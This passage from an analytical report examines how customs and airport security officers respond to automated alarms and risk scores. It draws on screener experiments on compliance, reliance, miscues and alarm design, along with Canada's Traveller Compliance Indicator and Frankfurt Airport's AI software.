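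In *Crossing the Line?*, immigration lawyer Bellissimo (2025) compared the TCI with predictive models that New Zealand's government had used in immigration. Those models included age, gender and ethnicity, and the public reaction helped bring about a charter on government algorithms in 2020. The comparison is limited because the reported TCI inputs don't include ethnicity, though travel history and type of identification can be closely related to nationality. Bellissimo called for plain-language assessments of the algorithm and of the tool's effects on privacy before full deployment.

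The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a mandatory questionnaire for automated decision systems, with 65 questions about risks and 41 about measures to reduce them. CBSA has published an *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* for its "Export Compliance Dashboard", a tool similar to the TCI that scores export shipments by comparing their declarations with past records. No assessment of the TCI itself appears to be public as of early December 2026, though the agency may have completed one.

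No results from the pilot appear to be public either, after about three years of use. A useful trial would compare similar crossings with and without the score and count both finds and referrals. A fall in fruitless referrals alone would not show that the tool works, because officers could achieve that by referring fewer people and missing more contraband. Beating random selection would not be enough either, because the agency already does so easily. In the three most recent years that CBSA reports, selective examinations of travellers' goods produced a result 13.7 to 17.3 times as often as random ones.

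Meanwhile, CBSA plans to give officers at road and ferry crossings new software with data analytics to help them make decisions. Percival (2026), in *Canada plans major overhaul of passport checks at US border*, reports that digital identity checks are expected to begin at all 117 highway crossings in early 2028. Travellers could choose to send a photograph, a customs declaration and their licence plate number in advance, which would move some of the work away from the booth, much as the TRESSPASS team proposed for its kiosks. CBSA says it wants officers to focus on "unknown and higher-risk travellers", so it will have to decide whether travellers who don't share these details count as unknown.

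## How officers respond to machine alarms

The calculations so far assume that officers open every bag the system recommends and leave the rest closed. In practice, officers dismiss some alarms and sometimes stop bags that raised none. Overriding the machine improves results only if officers can tell when it is wrong. The best evidence comes from airport security, where psychologists have tested professional screeners with simulated explosives detectors.

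### Ignoring alarms and trusting silence in the same shift

Researchers measure responses to alarms separately from responses to their absence. Compliance is how often operators act on an alarm when the machine gives one. Reliance is how often they treat a case as clear when the machine gives no alarm. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, calculated them as follows:

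Compliance = alarms the operator acts on ÷ all alarms

Reliance = cases without an alarm that the operator clears ÷ all cases without an alarm

The cry-wolf effect is a failure of compliance in which operators, after many false alarms, ignore correct ones too. Automation bias means using a machine's output instead of examining the evidence oneself. It can lead an officer to miss contraband because no alarm sounded (an omission error), or to act on an alarm that a proper look would have shown to be false. Some people have the opposite tendency and reject a machine's advice even when it is good, which De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova call algorithm aversion in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020).

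An officer can ignore alarms and trust the absence of an alarm too much in the same shift. Suppose an officer in the worked example handles 1,000 bags a shift with the scanner alone. The scanner flags about 100 bags, and on most shifts at most one of them contains contraband. Contraband gets through among the other 900 about once in five shifts. The officer learns, correctly, that nearly all alarms are false (99.2%) and nearly all unflagged bags are clean (99.98%). But an officer who acts on both lessons will stop looking closely at any bag.

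Compliance and reliance can also affect each other. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave volunteers a tracking task and a monitoring task with an imperfect alarm. Frequent false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, so volunteers responded less to the alarm and double-checked more when it was silent. A machine with many false alarms may therefore make some officers more watchful between alarms, though the extra checking takes time.

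High compliance with alarms does not necessarily mean that officers are performing well. In the worked example, only 0.8% of the scanner's alarms are correct, so a perfect officer would act on only those. Compliance and reliance are informative only when researchers calculate them separately for cases with and without a target.

Chavaillaz and colleagues tested 30 certified screeners and 31 students, and gave half of each group an aid for finding guns and knives. They had expected the students to follow the aid more, but the screeners scored higher on both compliance and reliance. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that the screeners used the aid to confirm their own decisions. The screeners may also have agreed with it more often simply because they were better at the task and the aid was usually right. It never missed a target, so it was always right when it gave no alarm. The aid improved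 the students' performance but not the screeners'.

### Why screeners ignore correct alarms

In most countries, a cabin bag that the explosives detector flags goes straight to a second screener, who searches it. In others, the first screener studies the X-ray image and decides whether the detector's red frame marks a real threat. The three experiments described below simulated this second arrangement.

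In 2020, David Huegli, Sarah Merks and Adrian Schwaninger published a test of 122 screeners. Huegli described it in *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), the newsletter of CASRA, a Swiss research centre that also provides training software for screeners. The screeners looked for guns, knives, bombs and bare explosives (explosive material without the other parts of a bomb). One group had no detector, and the others had a detector on one of three settings.

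| Setting | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Positive predictive value | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive detector, always on | 86% | 20% | 0.3 | 28% |
| Detector with fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 0.5 | 48% |
| Sensitive detector, on for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 0.3 | 32% |

The last setting imitated risk-based screening, in which the airport uses passenger and flight information to decide when to switch the detector on. Its hit rate was about a quarter of 86%, so in the simulation this information did not help select the bags that contained explosives. If it had helped, more than a quarter of the explosives would have been in the selected bags.

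The share of alarms that screeners acted on tracked the detector's positive predictive value, which is the share of its alarms that are correct. Two detectors were each right in 30% of their alarms, and screeners acted on about 30% of the alarms from each, even though one caught four times as many explosives as the other. When the more sensitive detector was always on, screeners ignored about half of its correct alarms for bare explosives. Screener and detector together found fewer bare explosives than the detector would have found alone.

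Screeners found 79% to 88% of complete bombs under every setting, even when the detector flagged only about one in five. They could recognise a bomb by eye, so they did not need the alarm or take its absence as a sign that the bag was safe. Alarms helped most with bare explosives, which screeners found hard to recognise, but screeners were also most likely to dismiss those alarms.

Dismissing alarms saved work. Screeners cleared most of the sensitive detector's false alarms, and wrongly stopped about as many bags as the groups whose detectors gave a quarter as many false alarms. They dismissed false alarms more often than correct ones, so they were not ignoring alarms at random.

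*Human-automation interaction in a simulated cabin baggage screening task*, a conference abstract with the same design, suggests that screeners used "probability matching", especially for difficult targets. If 30% of alarms are right, someone who matches probabilities acts on 30% of them. This is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell which alarms are right, because it catches only 30% of the flagged targets. Under the threshold rule, a screener should act on all such alarms or none, depending on the harm from a miss. A missed explosive is plainly more than about three times as bad as a needless search, so a screener should act on every alarm when the positive predictive value is 0.3.

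The match between compliance and predictive value does not by itself prove that screeners used this strategy, because a flawless screener would also act on exactly 30% of the alarms, the correct ones. The large share of correct alarms that screeners ignored is stronger evidence of a cry-wolf effect.

### When there is no alarm

With newer detectors, airports can let passengers leave electronics in their bags, which speeds up the queue but makes the images harder to read. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, tested how this affects screeners' use of alarms. They recruited 100 screeners at one international airport and analysed results from 98, excluding two who had been given the same identification number.

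The team randomly divided the screeners into three groups. One saw electronics in separate trays with no detector, another saw them in trays with a detector, and the third saw them inside bags with a detector. Each screener had up to 15 seconds to judge each of 384 images. Sixteen images contained a bomb, 16 a gun and 16 a knife, all inside electronic devices. The detector flagged 12 of the bombs and raised 34 false alarms, for a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 9%. The screeners knew these rates and had practised on 56 images with feedback.

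| With a detector | Electronics in trays | Electronics in bags |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms that screeners acted on | 58% | 46% |
| False alarms that screeners acted on | 13% | 8% |
| Bombs without an alarm that screeners missed | 60% | 82% |
| Clean images without an alarm that screeners cleared | 91% | 97% |
| All bombs found (calculated from the rows above) | about 54% | about 39% |

Screeners who viewed trays found more bombs with the detector than without it, but they also wrongly stopped nearly twice as many items. Both groups with a detector found fewer bombs than the detector alone, which flagged 75% of them. If they had sent every flagged item for a search, as the study recommends, they would have found at least 75%.

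The group with trays also shows why overall compliance can mislead. These screeners ignored 42% of the correct alarms and acted on some false ones. Overall compliance doesn't reveal these errors, because the screeners acted on about 25% of all alarms, close to the 26% that were correct.

When images were harder, officers complied less with alarms and relied more on the absence of an alarm. Huegli and colleagues attribute the bombs missed when there was no alarm to too much reliance on the detector. This reliance was sensible for most images, because very few images without an alarm contained a bomb, but it failed when the detector missed one.

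That explanation may be right, but the experiment can't fully separate trusting the machine from failing to see the bomb. No group viewed electronics inside bags without a detector, so nobody knows how many of these bombs screeners would have missed unaided. Screeners failed to act on more than half of the bombs in bags even when a red frame marked them, so many of the unflagged bombs were probably hard to see as well. A better test would show the same unflagged bombs to screeners with and without a detector and compare how many each group missed.

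Screeners also rated how much they trusted the detector, but their ratings had no significant relationship with either compliance or reliance. An agency that surveys its officers about trust in a new system would therefore learn little about how they use it.

### Alarms in the wrong place

In the 2022 experiment, the detector did not affect how well screeners found guns and knives, but the researchers never put a red frame on an image that contained a gun or knife. Huegli and colleagues did so in a 2025 experiment that tested miscues, which are frames in the wrong place.

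The team tested 112 screeners from one airport and analysed the results of 99, excluding six who had not completed all the images and seven with unusually low detection rates. Excluding those seven probably makes the screeners look somewhat better than those on an ordinary shift. The three groups saw the same number of correct and incorrect alarms, but the incorrect ones fell on different images.

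| Group | Wrong frames on clean images | Wrong frames on images with a gun or knife | Bombs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | 32 | 0 | 93% |
| Miscues only | 0 | 32 | 92% |
| Both errors | 16 | 16 | 90% |

Miscues mainly reduced the detection of knives. Both groups with miscues had knife detection rates about 8 percentage points lower than the group with ordinary false alarms. The drop was smaller for guns, which are larger and vary less in shape. The differences in bomb detection were not statistically significant.

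The average probably understates the effect of a single misplaced frame. In the group with only miscues, 16 of the 32 knife images had a misplaced frame. If screeners' performance on the other 16 was unaffected, the frame must have lowered it by about 16 points on the images where it appeared.

In the group with both errors, only eight knife images had a misplaced frame, yet screeners missed knives about as often. Huegli and colleagues suggest that inconsistency made the task harder. In the group with only miscues, a frame that did not mark a bomb always meant a weapon was somewhere else, and screeners may have learned to look for it. A real detector makes both kinds of error, so its operators can't learn this rule.

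Screeners acted on fewer incorrect alarms in the group with only miscues, which the study takes as evidence that they recognised many of them as incorrect. Part of this difference could come from the scoring, because screeners counted as complying only if they marked the item in the frame. A screener who ignored the frame and correctly marked the knife counted as not complying.

Screeners found 90% to 93% of bombs in this experiment, well above the detector's 75%. Even if they acted on every correct alarm, they must have found at least 60% of the bombs that the detector missed, compared with 18% to 40% in the 2022 experiment. The bombs in 2022 were inside electronic devices, which made them much harder to recognise. Together with the 2020 results, this suggests that screeners correct a detector's misses when they can see the target themselves, but seldom do so otherwise.

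No group in the 2025 experiment worked without a detector, so the experiment can't show whether a detector that makes miscues is worse for finding knives than having none. The finding still matters for customs, which looks for many kinds of goods at once. Software that draws a frame around a suspected packet of drugs could distract an officer from a weapon in the same suitcase. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 34* (2025) recommends that screeners inspect the whole image after an alarm.

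### Advice that fits a stereotype

The screeners saw images of bags with no information about the owners. A customs officer often knows the traveller's name and nationality, or can see the traveller, and may be more willing to believe an alarm about some people than others. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call this "selective adherence", which means following advice when it fits a stereotype about the person's group.

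*Human AI interactions in public sector decision making* reports three experiments in which participants judged teachers. They received a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, which gave no evidence of automation bias.

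The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. It made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert.

The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The researchers ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm that produced discriminatory results. The scandal may have made officials more careful, at least for a while. Officials may also behave differently at a busy counter than in a survey, where they have time and suspect that someone is studying bias.

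These results are compatible with the screener experiments, which tested something different. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked whether people defer more to a machine than to a human expert. The screener experiments had no human adviser, so screeners might have trusted a colleague who said "nothing there" just as readily as they trusted the absence of an alarm. For an agency deciding whether to introduce a machine, that comparison matters less than whether officers using the machine miss more contraband.

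Selective adherence would lead to unfair searches even if the score itself were fair. Suppose the system flags 1,000 travellers from each of two groups, and the same share of each is carrying contraband. If officers act on 60% of the flags in one group and 30% in the other, innocent travellers flagged in the first group are twice as likely to be searched. Testing the software alone would not reveal this disparity. The experiments with civil servants give no reason to assume that officers follow alerts selectively, but one null result soon after a national scandal is not enough to rule it out.

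Results from one setting may not apply to another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but concludes that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for their decisions.

### Do the results apply to customs?

The three screener experiments tested professionals on realistic images. In customs, the closest match is the work of officers who read X-ray images of suitcases with software that marks suspicious areas. Even in that work, targets are usually much rarer than in the experiments.

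| Setting | Images or bags with what the detector looks for | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 experiment | roughly 8–9% (calculated from the published rates) | 30–50% |
| 2022 experiment | 4.2% | 26% |
| 2025 experiment | 12% | 60% |
| Worked example, scanner only | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Worked example, scanner and dog both alarm | 0.1% | 11.4% |

Researchers need many targets to get enough data from about an hour of testing. Airports also add simulated targets by inserting stored images of weapons and bombs into pictures of real bags and by sending testers through with fake weapons and bombs. According to CASRA, about 1% to 2% of the images at a checkpoint therefore contain a real or simulated explosive. At that level, only about 4% to 8% of the alarms from the sensitive detector in the 2020 experiment would be correct, compared with 30% in the laboratory.

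If compliance continued to follow the positive predictive value, officers would act on very few customs scanner alarms. In the worked example, they would act on 0.8% of alarms, opening about 80 of the 10,070 flagged bags. If they could not tell which alarms were correct, they would probably find no contraband in those bags. No experiment has tested screeners at such a low predictive value, so the pattern may not hold there.

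Rare targets are also harder to notice, with or without a machine. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that when threats are rare, screeners become less inclined to report them and so miss more. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, found that security professionals failed to detect fake identity cards when these were rare, despite their experience. The experiments therefore probably understate how much customs officers would miss. Huegli and colleagues likewise expect miscues to do more harm in real work than in the test.

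But prevalence in customs varies widely, and Canada aims for a success rate of at least 18% when it examines targeted travellers. An officer who receives only well-chosen referrals experiences alarms much as a screener in the 2022 experiment did, and has more reason to act on them than an officer who screens every suitcase.

Customs officers see their false alarms but hardly ever their misses, which could strengthen both the cry-wolf effect and their tendency to rely on the absence of an alarm. Airport screeners get some correction because the system tells them when they miss a projected image.

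Training also differs between airport screeners and biosecurity officers. European rules require airport screeners to complete at least six hours of image training and testing every six months, according to Chavaillaz and colleagues. Cathy Hodge of Australia's agriculture department, whose officers X-ray baggage and mail for plants, animals and food, told CASRA that new staff received a short image course and that later training varied from place to place. The department began trialling more regular training in September 2025. If less-trained officers find more images difficult, the 2022 results suggest that they would dismiss more correct alarms and rely more on the machine when it gives no alarm.

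Hodge thought that many lessons from security screening could apply to biosecurity. Her department is a CASRA customer and the trial had run for only a few weeks, so this was an informed opinion and not yet a result. She also said that her officers must recognise a vast range of items, and that both the items of concern and the ordinary contents of suitcases change over time. Customs has a similar problem with drugs, tobacco and currency.

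Customs officers may sometimes be right to act on a smaller share of alarms than airport security screeners do, because a missed carton of cigarettes costs some tax, while a missed bomb can kill everyone on an aircraft. An officer who dismisses weak alarms for tobacco could be following the agency's priorities, as long as the officer does not also dismiss alarms for guns.

Applying the 2022 response rates to the worked example gives a rough idea of how much officers' responses to alarms matter. The example uses the scanner alone, and the calculation assumes that officers respond to bags exactly as the screeners responded to images.

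| How officers respond | Bags with contraband opened | Clean bags opened |
|---|---|---|
| Open every flagged bag and no others | 80 | 9,990 |
| Respond like screeners who saw electronics in trays | 54 | about 9,400 |
| Respond like screeners who saw electronics in bags | 40 | about 3,500 |
| Raise the threshold, then open every flagged bag | 60 | 1,998 |

Officers who responded like the screeners with trays would open nearly as many clean bags as officers who followed every alarm, but would find contraband in 26 fewer bags. Most of their needless searches would be of bags the scanner had not flagged. Officers who responded like the screeners with harder images would save a lot of work, but they would open more clean bags and find less contraband than officers who set a stricter alarm threshold and followed every alarm. Human judgement adds nothing useful in either case, but it could add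 a lot if officers recognised contraband as well as screeners recognised bombs in 2025.

The experiments have limits even as evidence about airports. The screeners worked on a simulator for an hour or an hour and a half and knew that researchers were testing them. No passengers were waiting, and missing a bomb had no consequences. Schwaninger worked on all three experiments and on the comparison of screeners with students, so independent teams should try to replicate the main findings. Detectors have also improved, and those based on computed tomography may have false alarm rates below 5%. This should reduce the cry-wolf effect, although most alarms would still be false if explosives were rare enough.

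### Officers with a combined score

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested border or customs officers with a fused risk score. Neither BAG-INTEL's published test nor the TRESSPASS simulation measured how officers respond to a score. Canada's border agency does not appear to have published how often its officers follow the Traveller Compliance Indicator.

The closest evidence comes from child welfare. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied hotline staff who saw a risk score calculated from administrative records when deciding whether to investigate reports of child maltreatment. A technical fault had made some scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. This result is more encouraging than those of the screener experiments, and it comes from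 real decisions.

But the hotline staff had also heard or read the caller's account, so they had something to check the score against. A customs officer who sees "11.4%" beside a closed suitcase may have much less to check it against. A red frame at least shows the officer where to look, and the officer can judge whether the object inside it seems harmless. A score that combines a scan, a dog's alert and a booking record gives the officer no single place to check. Based on the 2022 experiment, officers could then dismiss more of the high scores and look less closely at bags with low ones.

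Fusion could also have the opposite effect. When independent detectors have to agree, a larger share of alarms is correct. If compliance rises with that share (the positive predictive value), as it did in 2020, officers should take the combined alarm more seriously than the scanner's. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

How officers respond would depend largely on whether the displayed score is accurate. If the dog's handler could see the scanner's flags and the software did not correct for this, officers would find contraband far less often than the score indicated. They would soon have good reason to stop believing the score, and they might then discount accurate scores too, such as one for a bag the dog had sniffed before the scan.

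A useful experiment would have customs officers judge the same suitcases with no machine advice, with the separate indicators, and with the combined score. It would include some scores that were too high and some that were too low, and it would make contraband rare. To test for selective adherence, it would vary the information about the traveller while keeping the suitcase and the score the same. It would need far more images than the 384 and 534 in the screener experiments. If one bag in 1,000 contained contraband, an officer would have to judge 16,000 images to see as many targets as the 2022 test had bombs.

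## Designing the officer's review

An officer's check improves a decision only if it adds evidence that the score does not already contain. Whether it does depends partly on the officer's skill and partly on how the agency designs the review. The agency decides when and in what form the officer sees the score, who may dismiss an alarm, and how much effort it takes to disagree.

### Judging before or after seeing the result

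The clearest evidence on how a machine's answer shifts human judgement comes from face matching, which border officers do when they compare a traveller with a passport photograph. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 paid volunteers whether each of 12 pairs of photographs showed the same person, and analysed the answers of 343. One group saw only the photographs. The others also saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", and believed that the label came from a computer or another human. Each pair carried one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the rest, so the labels were right half the time.

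| Label | Matching pairs called "same" | Non-matching pairs called "same" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

The volunteers could tell matching from non-matching pairs about equally well with and without the labels. But a "same" label made them answer "same" for less similar pairs, so their mistakes became more like the machine's. They accepted 19 of every 100 false matches without a label, and 25 when the false matches were labelled "same". An officer checking the machine's results would therefore catch fewer of its errors.

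The label had the same effect whether volunteers thought it came from a computer or a human, although more of them distrusted other people's ability to identify a face (18%) than a computer's (8%). So telling officers to be wary of a label's source may not stop the label from influencing them.

The shift also changes how much weight a volunteer's answer should get in fusion. Without a label, volunteers were 3.7 times as likely to answer "same" for a matching pair as for a non-matching one. After a "same" label, this likelihood ratio was 2.9. Software that still multiplied by 3.7 would count part of the machine's evidence twice, though the error would be much smaller than with the dog handler who could see the scanner's flags.

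Howard and colleagues showed volunteers the label and the photographs together, so they did not test whether volunteers do better when they judge first and see the label afterwards. The volunteers were also untrained and had unlimited time.

Later experiments suggest that the machine's influence can be stronger, and that it can also help. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that people relied on the algorithm more when masks made faces harder to compare. *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) found that people did better with the algorithm's decision than without it, but never as well as the algorithm alone. They often left its errors uncorrected, even on pairs that people normally find easy, and overruled many of its correct decisions. *Automated face recognition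 assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, 2024) reports a benefit when mismatches are rare, as they are at a border.

Hiding the machine's result altogether would lose that benefit. A better procedure is for the officer to record a judgement first, then see the result and make the final decision. The first judgement can go into the score as separate evidence, but the final decision should not, because it partly repeats the score.

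Howard and colleagues suggest a similar approach for forensic examiners, with a third party combining the two judgements, but point out that staff who check travellers have only seconds. Having officers judge first also takes more work if they must not know which bags the machine has flagged. At ten seconds an image, reading all 100,000 scans in the worked example would take about 278 hours. Reading only the 10,070 flagged scans would take 28 hours, but officers would know that every image had been flagged. Mixing in an equal number of unflagged scans would bring the total to 56 hours and leave officers unsure whether any particular bag had been flagged.

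### A frame, a number, a level or a list of reasons

A frame around the suspicious area of an image shows the officer where to look. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2017) reports a test of such frames with 67 Dutch and Swiss customs employees, who searched cargo images for cigarettes, weapons and narcotics. Experts set the alarms by hand to imitate software with a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 25%, and half of all alarms were correct. Employees with the frames found more contraband than those without, and raised no more false alarms. The benefit was largest for guns and was about the same before and after four months of training.

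The test also included an aid that marked anomalies in the container's structure. Employees who used it found more contraband in the structure but missed more in the freight, much as airport screeners missed knives when a frame drew their attention elsewhere. An agency that adds a frame for one kind of contraband should therefore test whether officers still find other kinds.

How convincing the false alarms look also matters. In *Some cues are more equal than others*, by Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 120 psychology students searched 256 baggage images for guns and knives with the help of red frames. Half the students saw false alarms on objects that resembled a weapon, such as a roller support shaped a little like a gun, and the other half saw them on objects that did not, such as a plastic box.

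People can correct a machine more easily when its mistakes are easy to recognize. Students who saw plausible false alarms did worse, with a detection score (d′) of 2.14 compared with 2.57 for the other group. A score of 0 means guessing, and if both kinds of error were equally common, these scores would correspond to about 86% and 90% correct answers. Students who saw plausible false alarms also acted on 79% of all alarms, compared with 70% for the other group.

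Chavaillaz and colleagues warn that a more capable detector could therefore make its users perform worse. But both groups had the same number of false alarms, whereas a better detector would normally raise fewer. In the same experiment, students did better with software that was 91% accurate than with software that was 72% accurate. An agency should still buy the more accurate detector but not count on officers to catch its remaining errors.

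Half the students also read an explanation that the software fails because it can mistake a harmless object for a similar-looking weapon. This did not improve detection or change how much they trusted the software, but it slowed them down. When an image contained a weapon, they took 1.59 seconds to respond, compared with 1.37 seconds for the others. The explanation was brief and general, and Chavaillaz and colleagues recommend testing longer training with examples and feedback, and repeating such tests with professional screeners.

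Graded alarms, with levels such as "warning" and "danger", give officers more information than a plain alarm, but officers may not use it well. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, compared a two-level alarm ("danger" or "safe") with a four-level one that added "warning" and "possible safe". When the simulated system was right 90% of the time, students did worse with four levels than with two, and worse than the system would have done alone. At 70% and 80% there was no significant difference. Only 18 students took part, six at each accuracy setting, so the result supports testing graded alarms before using them but is too weak to justify rejecting them.

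The wording of the messages also needs care. In the 90% condition, about 89% of "danger" messages were correct, because 30% of the images contained a forbidden item. If the same system screened the 100,000 bags in the worked example, only about one "danger" message in 55 would be correct, and officers would soon stop taking the word seriously.

A number can be less misleading if it is a real probability and the officer knows what it refers to. "About 11 in 100 suitcases with these results contain contraband" is harder to misread than "risk 11.4", and adding an uncertainty range would show how precise the estimate is. But with only a number, the officer has nothing to check against the suitcase.

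A list of reasons could show the officer that the scanner marked an object, that the dog alerted, and whether the dog's handler had seen the scan. If the handler had seen it, the officer could recognise that the score was probably too high. But an officer who reads "11 in 100" and then sees the dog's alert listed below it might raise the estimate again, so the screen should make clear which evidence the score already includes. None of the experiments above tested such a list, but TSA has told a committee of the US National Academies that it was interested in cases where screeners of checked baggage lacked the information they needed to resolve an alarm correctly.

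### Clearing an alarm on screen or opening the bag

Customs, like airports, can either let officers dismiss alarms after examining the image (on-screen alarm resolution) or send every flagged bag straight to a physical search (automatic referral).

Studies of airport screeners support automatically referring bags that trigger an alarm, rather than letting the screener decide. Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, compared both arrangements with screening without a detector, using screeners from two airports. Automatic referral led to the best detection, with slightly more false alarms. Huegli and colleagues (2022) also supported automatic referral, after finding that screeners dismissed about half of the correct alarms. In 2025, they added that screeners should still look at every image, because detectors miss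 some bombs that people can recognise.

The full report of the 2020 experiment, *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020), recommends clear instructions on how to respond to a detector's alarms if fewer than half of them are correct. In the worked example, even suitcases with two alarms are far below that level, so customs would always need such instructions.

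One objection to opening every flagged bag is that agencies lack the staff. Sterchi and Schwaninger (2016) examined this for airports in *A first simulation on optimizing EDS for cabin baggage screening regarding throughput*. According to CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018), they simulated 192 combinations of conditions, varying the detector's false alarm rate, the screeners' experience and the time taken to resolve an alarm, and used the results to recommend ways of introducing detectors without slowing the queue. Huegli and colleagues cite this work when they argue that airports could search every flagged bag without extra staff if the false alarm rate were 5% or less.

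This answer does not apply to customs. A false alarm rate of 5% would still mean about 5,000 clean suitcases flagged in the worked example, and the agency can inspect only 600. Checkpoint staff can also resolve many alarms by testing a bag for traces of explosives, but no such test can show whether a traveller has declared cigarettes.

Unnecessary searches also burden travellers. If customs opened every suitcase the scanner flagged, about 125 of every 126 owners would have their belongings searched for nothing. People may accept this to keep a bomb off an aircraft, but it is hard to justify for a few cartons of tobacco. In customs, automatic referral makes sense only for flagged suitcases whose risk is above the threshold.

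A further objection is that automatic referral takes away officers' discretion, although they may have information that the software lacks, such as the traveller's earlier declaration of the goods. An agency can meet much of this objection by listing the grounds on which an officer may clear a flagged suitcase. It should also check what officers do in practice, because CASRA observes that security staff sometimes depart from a set process when they find an easier or quicker way.

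Whether officers should be free to clear a suitcase because the image looks harmless depends on how accurately they judge the images. Of the 564 suitcases with two alarms, 64 contain contraband. If officers respond like the 2022 screeners who saw electronics in trays, they act on 58% of correct alarms and 13% of false ones, so they open about 102 suitcases and find contraband in 37. This saves 462 inspections compared with automatic referral, but misses contraband in 27 suitcases. If we again assume that a miss does as much harm as 20 inspections, those misses do as much harm as 540 inspections, so automatic referral is better.

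Officers who acted on 80% of correct alarms and 10% of false ones would reverse the result. They would save about the same number of inspections, but their 13 misses would do only as much harm as 260 inspections. An agency therefore needs to measure how often its officers wrongly clear suitcases before it lets them overrule a high score.

### Making disagreement possible

An officer can override the system by leaving a suitcase closed when the system recommends opening it, or by opening one that the system would let through. Some designs allow only the first kind of override. In a&s Adria's *Inside the Transformation of Airport X-Ray Screening*, the manufacturer Smiths Detection describes checkpoints where operators see only flagged bags and the rest move on without anyone examining them. Officers can then correct the scanner's false alarms but not its misses, such as the 20 in the worked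 example.

Zhou tested a similar arrangement, in which the system hid the images it judged safe. Its ratings for faith did not differ significantly from those of the two-level and four-level alarms, though they were the lowest of the three when the system was right 70% or 80% of the time and the highest when it was right 90% of the time.

Showing officers every image would not necessarily help customs. If they responded to unflagged suitcases as the 2022 screeners did to trays, they would find about eight of the 20 containing contraband but also open some 8,000 clean ones. Opening an unflagged suitcase is more useful when the officer has evidence that the system lacks, such as a traveller's contradictory answers. The procedure should make it easy for officers to act on such evidence, without expecting them to review 90,000 images.

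Asking for a written reason only when an officer overrides the system rewards agreement. If an inspection takes ten minutes and writing a reason takes one, an officer who inspects against the system's advice spends eleven minutes, while one who inspects on its advice spends ten.

| System recommends | Officer decides | Minutes if only overrides need a reason | Minutes if every decision needs a reason |
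|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | 10 | 11 |
| Open | Leave closed | 1 | 1 |
| Leave closed | Open | 11 | 11 |
| Leave closed | Leave closed | 0 | 1 |

Suppose opening a suitcase takes 10 minutes and writing a reason takes one. If officers must give a reason only when they override the system, opening a suitcase takes nine minutes longer than leaving it closed when the system recommends opening it, and 11 minutes longer when it does not. Officers then have an incentive to follow the recommendation, whatever the evidence. If every decision needs a reason, the difference is 10 minutes in both cases. Officers still save time by leaving suitcases closed, but they no longer save any by agreeing with the system.

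Fear of blame probably discourages overrides more than the minute it takes to type an explanation. An officer who wrongly overrides the system has left a signed explanation of the mistake, while one who follows a wrong recommendation has left only a click and can blame the system. The records then contain many agreements that do not show whether the officer examined the image, and a low override rate may be mistaken for proof that the system is accurate. Officers can resist this pressure, as the child welfare staff described earlier did when they overrode wrong scores.

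If officers must always give a reason, they may start to enter "high score" each time. Asking for the reason before showing the score avoids this, because the officer has to describe something in the image, or state that nothing looks suspicious, without knowing whether this agrees with the score. The tens of thousands of suitcases that no officer reviews don't need a reason.

A second reader is most useful when an officer wants to clear a suitcase with a high score. Suppose each of the 564 suitcases stays closed only if two officers, each as accurate as the 2022 screeners were with trays, both clear it. They would open about 174 suitcases and find contraband in 53. Together, the inspections and the 11 misses would count as about 400 inspections, compared with 564 for automatic referral and about 640 for a single officer. The second officer would read 462 images, which takes less than two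 hours at 15 seconds each.

This gain assumes that the two officers make their mistakes independently. If the second officer always repeated the first one's mistakes, the extra reading would achieve nothing. Howard and colleagues cite earlier research in which pairs of people matched faces better than individuals, but not as well as they would have if their errors had been independent. At a minimum, the second officer should not see the first one's decision, though both may still miss an object that is hard for anyone to recognise.

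### Frankfurt Airport's prohibited-item software

Frankfurt Airport introduced software in January 2026 that marks prohibited items in cabin baggage, according to Future Travel Experience's *Fraport deploys intelligent AI-powered technology for monitoring at aviation security checkpoints*. The airport's operator, Fraport, uses it with more than 50 CT scanners across all terminals and calls this a first in Europe. The scanners come from Smiths Detection, the BAG-INTEL partner. Fraport's *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security* states that checkpoint staff make the final decision on what to do with the items the software finds.

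Fraport, the airport operator, and the German Federal Police tested the software at the airport for several months. Bielby (2025) reported in November that the police's technology centre had certified it (*Smiths Detection iCmore APIDS certified for use in German airports*). Fraport has run the security lanes since 2023, while the police approve new equipment, supervise the checks and certify the screeners (Fraport, *Frankfurt is the World’s First Airport to Regularly Use Walk-Through Scanners*).

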